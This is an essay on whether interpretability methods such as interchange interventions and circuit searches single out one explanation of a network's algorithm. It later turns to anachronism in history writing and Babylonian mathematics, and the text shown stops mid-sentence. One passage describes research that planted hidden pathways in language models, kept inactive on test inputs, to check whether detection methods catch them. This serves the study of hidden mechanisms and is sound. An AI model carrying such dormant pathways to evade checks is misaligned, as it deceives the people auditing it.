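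In the plot for genuine number agreement in Pythia, by contrast, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. One direction could therefore both separate the inputs and steer the output.

The location of the clusters is better evidence of parasitism than the right angle between the diagonals, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a sign of it. A linear map that stretches the plane can change the angle, but it moves the clusters and the regions together. If the second coordinate of the plane helped represent a real carry, moving a sum without a carry into the other cluster would add ten to its answer. In the plot, this move mostly leaves the answer unchanged. Copying both coordinates should therefore remove the effect, just as copying both h₁ and h₂ does in the three-unit network.

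The definition of a parasite feature is still incomplete because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a phrase Sutter and colleagues say they use informally. They suggest two conditions, either of which should generally be enough. The first is that the properties are unrelated in the training data, and the second is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output. Gender and verb number meet the first condition, but a carry and an increase of ten don't, since column addition connects them. The verdict on Llama therefore depends on how the network works inside, which is what the researcher was trying to find out.

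### Deleting the variable

A successful swap shows that a variable is sufficient to change the answer. To test whether Llama needs the variable, Sutter and colleagues removed both coordinates from the activations at layer 20. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. In ten trials that removed random pairs of coordinates instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. Removing the supposed carry thus had slightly more effect than removing a random pair, but still very little. Nearly half of all pairs of last digits produce a carry, so a model that relied on this variable should have made many more mistakes without it.

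However, later parts of a language model sometimes take over when an earlier part stops working, so Sutter and colleagues accept that the deletion is strong evidence but not proof. The test also can't be used for gender and verbs, because Pythia doesn't follow the absurd rule to begin with, so there is no performance for a deletion to damage.

### Activations that only interventions produce

In the three-unit network, the swap set h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 on every input. Rejecting every swap that creates unnatural activations would catch such cases, but it would also reject many other swaps, because *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that most methods routinely create such activations. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1. If the base is at (0, 1) and the source is at (1, 0), copying the first unit's value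 from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Enough swaps of this kind will always produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The paper also reports unnatural activations with three common methods, including a version of DAS.

Many of these departures from natural activations are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others produce the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't use on natural inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a network assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is positive, and the third unit is 0 for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input from class B turns on only the third unit, and the network outputs A. An unnatural activation can also seem harmless on the inputs tested but change the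 output in another context. The paper proposes penalizing unnatural activations while fitting the map, but offers no general way to distinguish harmless departures from misleading ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for methods that claim to distinguish genuine successes from misleading ones. They planted extra pathways in four language models and tuned them to stay inactive on every test sentence, so the models' answers didn't change. They then switched the pathways off to find which successful swaps had depended on them and were therefore misleading. Distance from natural activations was a poor guide. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures ranked a misleading success as more unnatural than a genuine one only 21–46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through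 a planted pathway, whereas altering it through the model's original mechanism may take a larger change.

The DAS search made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed units outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task went through those pathways. DAS searches for any intervention that changes the answer, and using the planted pathway was often the easiest way to do that.

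Looking at later layers was more successful. This method restricts each later unit to its range on natural inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well when a pathway pushed individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on units outside their normal range, which is reassuring about the first kind of pathway. But when planted pathways stayed in range, the same measure caught at most 2.6% of misleading successes. A parasite feature may well stay in range too, since its steering direction can be one that the network normally uses.

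### Absurd hypotheses as controls

Sutter and colleagues also tested implausible versions of the carry hypothesis. They kept the same sums, the same layer of Llama and the same kind of map, but trained the map so that switching the carry would change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. They tested all nine numbers, and each version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition adds 7, for example, when the last digits total ten or more, so the high score for 10 is weak evidence that Llama carries.

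They got a similar result with short reviews, such as a sentence praising a breakfast or a concert. Llama had to judge whether each review was positive, which depends on the adjectives. A map trained to make the topic control the judgment shifted the relative probability of the two verdicts by a factor of about 37, on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data. The effect was less clean than for sums, because swaps between reviews on the same topic also shifted the verdict.

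An untrained copy of the network could miss what these controls catch, because it may have no direction that reliably adds seven to an answer, which would leave a map nothing to link the carry to. A trained model has many such directions, so an absurd hypothesis with the same inputs and an equally simple effect gives a fair estimate of the score that the map can reach without help from the proposed algorithm.

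The sensible hypothesis can still be true even if the absurd one succeeds. A map flexible enough to link a carry to an increase of 7 could also find a real carry, if the network had one. The researcher can make the map less flexible until the absurd hypotheses fail, then check whether the sensible one still succeeds. In Llama, plain rotations had already failed to find the carry, though the model might still represent one in a form that no linear map can isolate.

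## When several algorithms pass the same test

In the Llama experiment, absurd hypotheses passed because the map was too flexible. Even with a well-chosen map and no measurement error, several sensible algorithms may pass the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions together allow only one value for it. If all we know about a rectangle is that its area is 12, its length isn't identifiable, however precisely we measure the area, because the rectangle could be 3 by 4 or 2 by 6.

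Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to networks. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations meet the same standard of evidence. They count two explanations as incompatible if both concern the same behavior and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or its location in the network. Quine's two grammars were non-identifiable as long as linguists relied on speakers' verdicts.

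### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers search for explanations in two ways. In one, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that can produce the behavior. They switch off everything else and count how often the circuit's answers differ from the full network's. They then work out what the circuit's units compute. For example, they might find forty units that can add by themselves, and then notice that some of these are active whenever the last digits total ten or more.

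Distributed alignment search instead follows the "what-then-where" strategy: it starts with a candidate algorithm, then looks for where the network implements it. It measures success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Researchers using either strategy tend to write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether these standards single out one explanation, using networks so small that a computer could try nearly every candidate. Their first network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

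The search that started with circuits tried every possible one and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. It then checked each circuit layer by layer for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched each unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. The search that started with algorithms tested only two formulas for XOR but found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula. These are mappings with an IIA of 1 that aren't just narrower versions of others.

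They repeated the search on many networks trained to compute simple logic gates. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures are too low, because the search skipped the larger circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

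The numbers fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, probably because it had less spare capacity for each. Beyond four gates, they did not fall significantly further. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

### Rivals and variants

Many of these explanations are equivalent. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas, out of 56 candidates, that passed. One is "not both, and at least one". Another is "not (both or neither)", which means the same thing. The search matched the two formulas to the same units, except that a unit represents "both" in one formula and "not both" in the other. Setting that unit to 1 in one description is the same as setting it to 0 in the other, so no experiment could distinguish them. The remaining two formulas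 are related in the same way. The four formulas, with twelve mappings in total, therefore amount to two formulas with six mappings.

Other explanations differ in which details they keep. The same network contains a circuit with 24 readings. One of its units is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a cut-off near zero, the unit computes "not both", and with a cut-off of 0.32 it computes "neither". Half of the readings use the first label and half use the second. Both labels are correct but incomplete, and describing the unit as counting the 1s would cover both.

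But some of the 24 readings are true rivals. In one pair, the readings agree about the first four units, which I will call P, Q, R and S:

| Inputs | P: not both | Q: neither | R: if P then Q | S: P or Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On one reading, the output is "not R" and doesn't depend on S. On the other, it is "S and not R". Both fit every row, because they disagree only when R and S are both 0, and no input produces that combination. An interchange intervention can produce it by taking R from the input (0, 1) and S from (1, 1). The first reading then predicts an output of 1, and the second predicts 0.

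Two descriptions are rivals if they predict different results for some input or intervention that both are meant to cover. The "clock" and the "pizza", two algorithms for modular addition, are rivals. The dispute about S makes no difference to the network as it stands, since the network never reaches the disputed state by itself. But further training that altered S could change the network's answers if the second reading is right, and not if the first is.

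### Comparing algorithms through their implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a general definition in which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two wordings of XOR are equivalent under this definition, but the two readings of the output unit are not, because one could build a network whose output ignores S.

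The definition works only at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that all algorithms for the same function become equivalent if we may choose any level. Column addition and a lookup table, for instance, are identical when we describe each as a single step from two numbers to their sum. A network can therefore have several correct descriptions at different levels.

Their proof also uses a network that runs two algorithms side by side and averages the results. Suppose a network adds 27 and 64 both by column addition and by estimating, and gets 91 each way. It isn't simply false to say that the network implements either algorithm. But if we switch off the carry, column addition gives 81 while the estimate stays at 91, so the output drops to 86 rather than the 81 we would expect if the network used only column addition.

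Sun and Toneva also devised a way to compare two networks without first interpreting them. They make altered copies of each network by changing parts that hardly affect its answers. They check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own copies more closely than those of the other network, allowing for linear maps. The score is 1 if the copies and the other network are equally close overall, and 0 if the copies are always closer.

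They tried this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for repeated numbers by comparing or counting. With 100 networks for each algorithm, the score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method detected that some of the algorithms were more similar than others.

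They then compared language models on the task of working out which of two people received something. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. These scores agree with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, but they are weaker evidence about algorithms, because models in one family share their training data and general design, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use.

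### What IIA leaves out of the comparison

An interchange intervention would settle the dispute about S, but IIA can't distinguish every pair of algorithms. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that IIA, which compares only outputs, "never inspects the inner workings" of the proposed algorithm.

Muratore and Mathis took advantage of this by leaving out the algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher would normally write a program that finds the right option, records its position and outputs the label at that position. They specified only the four labels and a rule that a swap should transfer the chosen position from one question to the other. On a standard benchmark, their method located variables about as well as a search trained on a full algorithm's answers, given the same amount of data and training.

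If researchers find a carry in a network that adds two numbers, and test it only by swapping its value between inputs, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) will be the same for every algorithm that uses the carry in the same way. One algorithm might get the carry by adding the last digits of the two numbers, and another might look it up in a table of the hundred possible digit pairs. To distinguish these algorithms, researchers would have to intervene on the steps that produce the carry.

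### From toy networks to language models

The XOR results prove that the usual standards don't guarantee a unique explanation, but we can't infer from them how many rival algorithms would fit a language model. XOR has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has to agree with the network in very few cases. A language model has far more inputs and tasks, which should rule out more candidates, but it also has far more units in which to find them. Méloux and colleagues also checked a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which forms a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with the intact earlier layers.

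For language models, the evidence so far is mostly about circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could identify who received something when all other connections were set to zero. They penalized reusing connections from a circuit already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every answer right but shared only 96 connections. Without the penalty, the circuits from twenty searches with different random starting points averaged 99.95% accuracy, and only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

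Chen and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. Setting more than 95% of the connections to zero takes the network far from normal operation, and using gradient descent to choose which ones to keep is a kind of training. With about 32,500 connections to choose from, the search may sometimes assemble a circuit that the intact network doesn't rely on.

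*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which different circuits seem to be variants of one mechanism. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of random words, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, even two circuits for words of similar frequency shared only 38.5% of their combined connections. But adding the connections found only for one frequency range to a shared core raised accuracy on other ranges by 81–97% as much as on that range. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

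The same procedure detected a real difference in small networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized word after another. The circuits for the two cues differed in structure and could not substitute for each other. This result makes it more likely that the copying circuits in Pythia were interchangeable samples of one mechanism, at least at the level of connections between components.

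Redundancy can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied questions that take two steps to answer. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is Scar, but reaching it requires first identifying Simba. Copying the activations of 12 selected units from a simpler question about Simba into the two-step question often changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units, for three models and up to 11 questions each. The full group changed the model's preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no units in common could each change it too.

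These subsets need not belong to separate mechanisms. The units' effects were roughly additive, so any subset with a large enough total effect could push the model over the threshold. This would also explain why such subsets were more common when the model was initially less confident, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after looking at some of the data.

### Choosing among the survivors

Some philosophers would say that an explanation only has to help us predict and control the network, so it doesn't matter if a network has several. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison supports keeping several variants and using whichever is most convenient. It doesn't justify treating rivals the same way, because an engineer who plans to retrain the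 XOR network needs to know whether the output depends on S. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends describing a circuit as a handle for interventions, and not as *the* mechanism, until researchers have ruled out the alternatives. That seems right, but researchers who accept it should also use "implements" more sparingly.

Simplicity is a poor way to choose between rival algorithms. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra unit should disqualify an otherwise good explanation. Simplicity also depends on which operations have their own symbols. If we build formulas from "and", "or" and "not", then "not both, and at least one" takes four operations and "not (both or neither)" takes five. If we add a single symbol for "neither", the second formula takes three and the first still takes four. This changes which formula is simpler without changing what we are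 claiming about the network.

We also don't know how much accuracy we should give up for a simpler explanation. The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found had three connections and got 86.7% of the answers right. When they excluded these three connections from the search, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it found one for each of the two word orders in the test sentences. So for each word order, the smallest circuit was not the only one that worked.

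A circuit that works in isolation may not be the one the full network uses, so Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires a causal justification for excluding each component. One common check is to remove the circuit and see whether the rest of the network fails. Both large circuits in GPT-2 passed this check. When either was removed, the remaining connections scored about 46% on a choice between two names. Yet the connections left after removing the first circuit included all but 96 of those in the second, which worked perfectly by itself. The check can therefore make a circuit seem indispensable even when another circuit can do the task.

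Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the network's behavior works better, because some of the differences between circuits that pass the same test arise from the test requiring too little. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, and the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. When they required circuits only to choose the right name, the lowest overlap fell to 6%.

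Using several criteria can also rule out more candidates than using one, provided they don't share a weakness. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 units that seemed to help a model answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas zeroing random units had almost no effect. The units' contributions added up neatly, and the effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same every time. Any constant signal that the model needs would have passed the earlier checks, whether or not it has anything to do with capitals.

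*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes checking specificity, meaning whether a circuit for one task differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. For some circuits, removing the components for one task hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own components. This check can expose a circuit made up of components the model needs for tasks in general, but two rival algorithms for the same task could both pass it. To choose between them, researchers need to find where their predictions differ and intervene there. A single swap would be enough to decide between the two readings of the XOR network's output.

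## Anachronism and rational reconstruction in the writing of history

Historians also have to choose between rival accounts of how someone reasoned, but they cannot intervene on a dead person's reasoning to test them. They work from what survives, mostly texts, and often describe it in words that the people they write about never had. Since the 1930s they have argued about when using such words distorts the past and when it helps us understand it.

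### Butterfield and Whig history

In 1931 the historian Herbert Butterfield published a short polemic, *The Whig Interpretation of History*. The Whigs were an English party that had fought for the power of Parliament since the late seventeenth century. *In Defense of Presentism* (Armitage, 2022) quotes Butterfield's complaint that many historians sided with Protestants and Whigs, praised revolutions as long as they had succeeded, and told a story that amounted to "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Whig history, in this sense, is history told as progress towards the historian's own time.

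*Nature and history* (Bouterse 2016) discusses Butterfield's example of a Whig historian who imagines that the British constitution came down to us safely in spite of centuries of conflict. Butterfield replied that the conflicts produced it. Anyone who looks for the constitution in the sixteenth century will see its outlines there, although it did not yet exist. Butterfield also thought that shorter histories tend to be more Whig, because their authors have to leave most things out and are tempted to keep whatever led to the present.

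Butterfield did not object to describing past work in later concepts. Jardine (2003) points out in *Whigs and Stories* that he was quite willing to call ancient and early modern studies of nature "science". In the 1970s, historians of science began using "Whig" to criticize describing past work in later concepts. They were establishing their own profession at the time and wanted some distance from the teaching and promotion of science. They objected to phrases such as Aristotle's "biology" and Descartes's "epistemology".

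An anachronism in the ordinary sense puts something in the wrong period, like the clock in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. Bouterse calls such an anachronism causal if it asserts something that could not have been the case at the time. A conceptual anachronism only describes the past in concepts that were not available then. A historian who writes that ships brought plague bacteria to Europe in 1347 is using a concept that nobody on board had, but the claim about the ships can still be true. Every historian should avoid causal anachronisms. The dispute is about whether conceptual ones are also mistakes, or lead to mistakes.

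### Skinner's mythologies

*Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (Skinner, 1969) is the best-known attack on conceptual anachronism. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, objected to colleagues who read the classic works as answers to a fixed set of timeless questions. He called the resulting errors "mythologies".

The mythology of doctrines comes from expecting every classic writer to have a doctrine on each standard topic. Historians then inflate a few scattered remarks into a doctrine, or blame the writer for lacking one. Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, who in the fourteenth century compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern readers know the theory that a state must separate these powers to keep its citizens free, so scholars debated whether Marsilius held it. But that theory grew out of a view of the fall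 of the Roman Republic that writers first proposed some two centuries after his death. Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle and wasn't discussing political freedom.

The mythology of coherence comes from assuming that a writer's works must form a system. John Locke is famous as a liberal, but in his earliest political writings he defended a markedly authoritarian position. A historian who treats "Locke's politics" as a single liberal doctrine describes views that Locke held in his fifties and would have rejected in his thirties. In *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, Asard quotes Skinner, who called such work "a history of thoughts which no one ever actually succeeded in thinking".

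Historians fall into the mythology of prolepsis when they confuse a work's later significance with what its author was doing. Some critics have called Rousseau an apologist for totalitarianism and held him specially responsible for it. His books may have influenced people who built totalitarian states in the twentieth century, but it doesn't follow that he was recommending such a state. Skinner allowed that historians may call Locke a founder of liberalism, as long as they don't claim he intended to found it.

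The general criterion behind these examples is that we cannot say people meant or did something if they could never have accepted that as a correct description. Marsilius could not have accepted that he was contributing to a debate about the separation of powers, because the debate did not exist.

The criterion is convincing for what people meant, but much less so for what they did. The sailors of 1347 were spreading bacteria, though they could not have accepted that description. Bouterse objects that, taken literally, the criterion would exclude every sociological or psychological explanation that the people it describes would not recognize. Butterfield himself thought historians could and should understand past people better than those people understood themselves, for instance by noticing how circumstances had shaped their thinking.

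It is also unclear how much we may teach a historical figure before asking whether he "could have accepted" a description of what he meant. If we could explain the later theory to Marsilius, he might understand it and still deny that he had meant it. The description would then be wrong because he had been making a different point, not because he lacked the vocabulary.

Skinner's own method was to find out what an author was doing in writing a sentence. He took the idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people also act by speaking, for example when they warn or promise. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli advised rulers to learn when not to be virtuous. The words are easy to understand, but only someone who knows the advice books of the time can tell that he was attacking their moral conventions. Historians can therefore test an interpretation against evidence outside the text.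 If other advice books had contained the same advice, Machiavelli could not have been attacking them by giving it.

### Lakatos and the footnotes

Skinner wanted historians to recover what people had in mind. The philosopher of science Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, was more interested in whether scientists' decisions were rational, and was willing to depart from the historical record to show that they were. A rational reconstruction, in his sense, retells an episode in science as a series of reasonable steps.

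What counts as reasonable depends on one's theory of scientific method. A historian who thinks that science generalizes from hard facts will look for observations and the laws that scientists drew from them. A follower of Karl Popper will look for bold theories and the experiments that refuted them. Lakatos looked for research programmes, which are series of theories that share a core of assumptions. A programme is progressive while it successfully predicts new facts, and it degenerates when it only explains facts after they are discovered. For example, followers of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus, whereas followers of Tycho Brahe could explain them only afterwards. By this standard, a dispute over which side was first matters to science and need not be vanity.

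Lakatos used "internal history" to mean the part of history that a theory of method can explain as rational. He called the rest "external history" and left it to psychologists and sociologists. But he said that internal history might be a "radically improved version" of events. For example, Niels Bohr may not have thought of electron spin when he proposed his model of the atom in 1913, but Lakatos would include spin in Bohr's programme because it fits naturally with the original outline. He suggested that a historian could tell the rational story in the main text and use footnotes to show where actual history "misbehaved" by departing from it.

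Lakatos did something like this with William Prout, a chemist who proposed that the atomic weight of every element is a multiple of hydrogen's. According to Schindler's *Beyond footnotes*, Lakatos depicted Prout as knowing that the atomic weight of chlorine was 35.5 but believing that it ought to be 36. In fact Prout thought it was 36, as Lakatos admitted in a footnote. The main text makes Prout an example of a scientist who reasonably keeps a theory despite contrary evidence, although he faced no such evidence about chlorine.

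Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, called the result "philosophy fabricating examples". He said a historian would not put a report into a narrative while knowing it to be false. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected to inventing beliefs for historical figures to score philosophical points. Another objection was that Lakatos's approach was circular, because he wanted to test theories of method against the history of science, and a theory is bound to pass if it has already been used to select and alter that history.

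Lakatos later described the suggestion about footnotes as an unsuccessful joke. Schindler thinks the distortions in Lakatos's examples were minor, though he agrees that nobody should make a general practice of them. He finds a better test in Lakatos's work, which is to keep the historical facts unaltered and compare how many of them each theory of scientific method can explain as rational. For example, Newtonian physicists kept their theory for decades although it could not explain a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. By Popper's rules they were irrational dogmatists, whereas Lakatos can say that they were sticking with a successful programme.

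This removes the fabrication, but counting rational decisions favours the most permissive theory, since a theory on which every decision is rational would explain all of them. Paul Feyerabend made a related complaint about Lakatos, who set no limit on how long a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme. Lakatos replied that it is rational to play a risky game as long as one doesn't deceive oneself about the risk. If so, he could probably call almost any stubborn scientist rational, and fitting many cases is only weak evidence for his theory.

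Lakatos had a good answer to historians who wanted to collect facts without any theory. They cannot record everything, so they have to select, and their selection reflects some idea of what matters in science. Hull (1979), in *In Defense of Presentism*, makes the same point about L. Pearce Williams, who wanted to keep philosophers out of history because history was an inductive science. Williams probably did not reach that principle inductively, by surveying past histories of science. But a theory about what to look for does not entitle a historian to change what they find. Prout's beliefs about chlorine, for example, are a matter of record whichever theory of method the historian holds.

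### Rorty's two reconstructions

Rorty (1984), in *The historiography of philosophy*, considers the same conflict among historians of philosophy. Some philosophers treat Aristotle or Kant as a colleague they can argue with, and restate his views in the terms of current debates. Others call this anachronistic and place each thinker among his contemporaries. Rorty called the first approach rational reconstruction and the second historical reconstruction. He used "rational reconstruction" differently from Lakatos, because its main purpose for him was to converse with dead philosophers, not to explain how a science grew.

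Rorty argued that we should both force our problems on dead philosophers and make their errors look less silly, "but do them separately". Historians of science already do this. Nobody thinks it anachronistic when they say that Aristotle had a false model of the heavens, or that Galen did not understand how blood circulates. They can then explain, in a different part of the work, why these views made sense to Aristotle and Galen.

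Lakatos could have avoided the trouble over Prout by keeping his rational reconstruction separate from the history. He could have written that a supporter of the hypothesis might reasonably have kept it even after learning the true weight of chlorine, and then reported what Prout himself knew. Readers could then have accepted the argument about rationality without being misled about Prout.

Rorty's comparison with science works less well for his other examples. We can confidently correct Galen because the evidence about blood is overwhelming, but the evidence about the existence of God is not. Rorty still thought we should be equally willing to say that Leibniz did not know that God doesn't exist. He thought we hesitate only because some of our colleagues don't know it either. When a rational reconstruction corrects a dead author, the correction is only as good as the beliefs of the person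 who makes it. Another philosopher might reconstruct Leibniz with different beliefs and find him right.

### The case for later concepts

Some defenders of present-day concepts point out that historians could not do their work without them. Hull gives the example of an undated document that mentions an eclipse. A historian can use modern celestial mechanics to work out the date without implying that whoever wrote the document knew any. Historians can thus use present-day knowledge to learn about the past without attributing that knowledge to the people they study.

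Historians also have to explain what they find to living readers. Writing about Greek science in classical Greek would avoid modern words, but Hull compares this to Lewis Carroll's joke about using a country as its own map. Some historians object to calling anyone a biologist before 1802, when Lamarck coined the word "biologie". Hull replies that Pasteur's work is further from Lamarck's than Lamarck's is from Aristotle's. A historian can use the modern word and warn readers of the differences, or use the old word and explain it, and the explanation is the same either way. But Hull objects to confusing the old ideas with the modern ones. Darwin, for example, believed that particles he called gemmules carry inheritance. It would be wrong to say that he meant by "gemmule" what a geneticist means by "gene", or to criticize him for not meaning it.

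Jardine goes further, arguing that conceptual anachronism is indispensable for interpretation and that professional historians rarely commit the kind that makes nonsense of past deeds. In other articles he considers its limits. Historians may use modern epidemiology to grasp the horrors that people faced during the Black Death, and modern astronomy to make sense of Tycho Brahe's claim to have measured the parallax of Mars, a small shift in the planet's apparent position. They may even say that people unknowingly acted from class interest, provided they also explain why those people failed to see it. But they should not describe an early modern "office" as if it were a salaried job, because the word then meant something else.

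These examples suggest that a historian may use a later concept as long as the account does not imply that something existed when it did not. That is a sensible minimum, but a writer could meet it and still produce the kind of history Butterfield disliked, by reporting true things only about the winners. Jardine therefore also expects historians to pay enough attention to how people saw their own activities. He gives no fixed rule for how much is enough, which he says depends on the subject and purpose of each history.

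Armitage finds that historians use "presentism", their usual word for letting the present intrude on the past, in at least five senses. The first two are the story of progress that Butterfield described and the idealist view that all history is in some sense contemporary, because historians choose their questions and construct their answers in the present. The others are interpreting the past in terms it would not have recognized, neglecting remote periods in favour of recent ones, and living in a culture in which the present crowds out both past and future. Armitage thinks that some forms of presentism are compatible with good history. He is surely right that current concerns can prompt a good question, but they don't make any particular answer more likely, so this defence does little to help someone who has already read a modern doctrine into an old text.

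Robert Lamb's *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, by contrast, challenges Skinner's argument itself. In *Visions of Politics* (2002), Skinner still held that it is misguided to look for lasting wisdom in the classic texts. Lamb accepts that we should ask what authors were doing in writing as they did, but argues that some may have been trying to make an abstract argument that would hold beyond their own time and place. If so, reading the argument that way respects their intention, and Skinner's insistence on local context may distort it. Lamb sees no reason a historian shouldn't say that Hume held a certain view about induction.

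This seems correct, and it makes Skinner's method more useful, because historians must then investigate whether each author was addressing a local quarrel or a general problem. Lamb adds that it matters whether Skinner's method is necessary for interpreting a text correctly or is only a heuristic that often helps. The mythologies are valuable as a heuristic. A historian who has read about Marsilius will be slower to find doctrines in scattered remarks, even if some writers did anticipate later doctrines.

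### Availability, truth and usefulness

Much of this dispute comes from running together three questions about a description. One can ask whether the concept was available to the person, whether the description is true of what the person did, and whether it is useful to us now. The answers vary independently:

| Description | Was the concept available? | Is it true? | Is it useful now? |
|---|---|---|---|
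| Marsilius held a doctrine of the separation of powers | No | No, he was making a different point | No, it hides his actual argument |
| Galen misunderstood the circulation of the blood | No | Yes | Yes for assessing his medicine, but it doesn't explain why he believed what he did |
| Aristotle was a biologist | No | Yes if this means someone who studies living things, no if it means a member of a modern profession | Yes, with a warning |
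| Prout stood by his hypothesis although he knew chlorine's weight was 35.5 | Yes | No | Only as an imaginary example |

Searching for a word is not enough to find out whether a concept was available. A contributor to a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2019) points out that the history of the word "citizen" is not the history of the concept we now use it to express. People can also have a concept without having a single word for it. Jardine argues that biology began when researchers adopted a certain programme for studying living things and built institutions to carry it out, which need not have happened when the name "biology" appeared.

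For certain concepts, a description of people in the past can be true only if the concept was available at the time. Bouterse explains this with the work of the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that some kinds of people come into existence together with the category that describes them. Hacking compared such kinds to gloves, which exist because people had the idea of them, and contrasted them with horses, which would exist anyway. If being a scientist is like playing a game, which nobody can do without knowing it, then nobody could have been a scientist before the idea existed. The historian Andrew Cunningham argues this, and says that earlier thinkers were doing natural philosophy, whose main purpose was to know God through nature. Peter Dear replies that natural philosophy did not always have this purpose, and that some nineteenth-century science did.

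Bouterse points out that neither side in that debate is more guilty of presentism than the other. They disagree about what "scientist" means and about what people in the past were doing. A historian who calls Aristotle a scientist should therefore say whether the word implies anything about how Aristotle understood his own work. If it does, the historian needs evidence from Aristotle's texts that he understood it that way. Otherwise, the historian needs only to show what Aristotle did, but can't then use the word to explain why he did it.

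Usefulness is the easiest of the three to establish and the most tempting to mistake for truth. A modern restatement can make an old argument clearer, shorter and easier to check even if the original author reasoned in a completely different way. The temptation is especially strong in mathematics, which Guicciardini (2021) considers the most continuous of the sciences in *Anachronism(s) in the history of mathematics*. Historians of mathematics have argued over whether Greek and Babylonian authors were really doing algebra.

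## Reconstructing the procedures of ancient mathematicians

Historians began reading Babylonian clay tablets as algebra in the late 1920s. They could follow the numbers before they understood the technical words, and the numbers matched what a modern student would write. No one noticed until the 1980s that the words pointed to a different way of working.

### A square and its side

BM 13901 is a tablet in the British Museum from the eighteenth century BCE. CDLI's *Mathematical text BM 13901, the manual of quadratic problems* describes it as a list of 24 problems about squares and rectangles, arranged from simple to complex. In the first problem, the area of a square and its side add up to 3/4, and the student has to find the side. The scribe counted in sixtieths, so 3/4 appears as 45, 1/2 as 30 and 1/4 as 15. In modern numbers, the solution is:

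1. Halve 1, which gives 1/2.
2. Multiply 1/2 by 1/2, which gives 1/4.
3. Add 1/4 to 3/4, which gives 1.
4. Take the square root of 1, which is 1.
5. Subtract 1/2, which leaves 1/2.

The side is 1/2, and indeed 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. A modern student would write the problem as x² + x = 3/4. For any equation x² + bx = c, with b and c positive, the quadratic formula gives the positive solution

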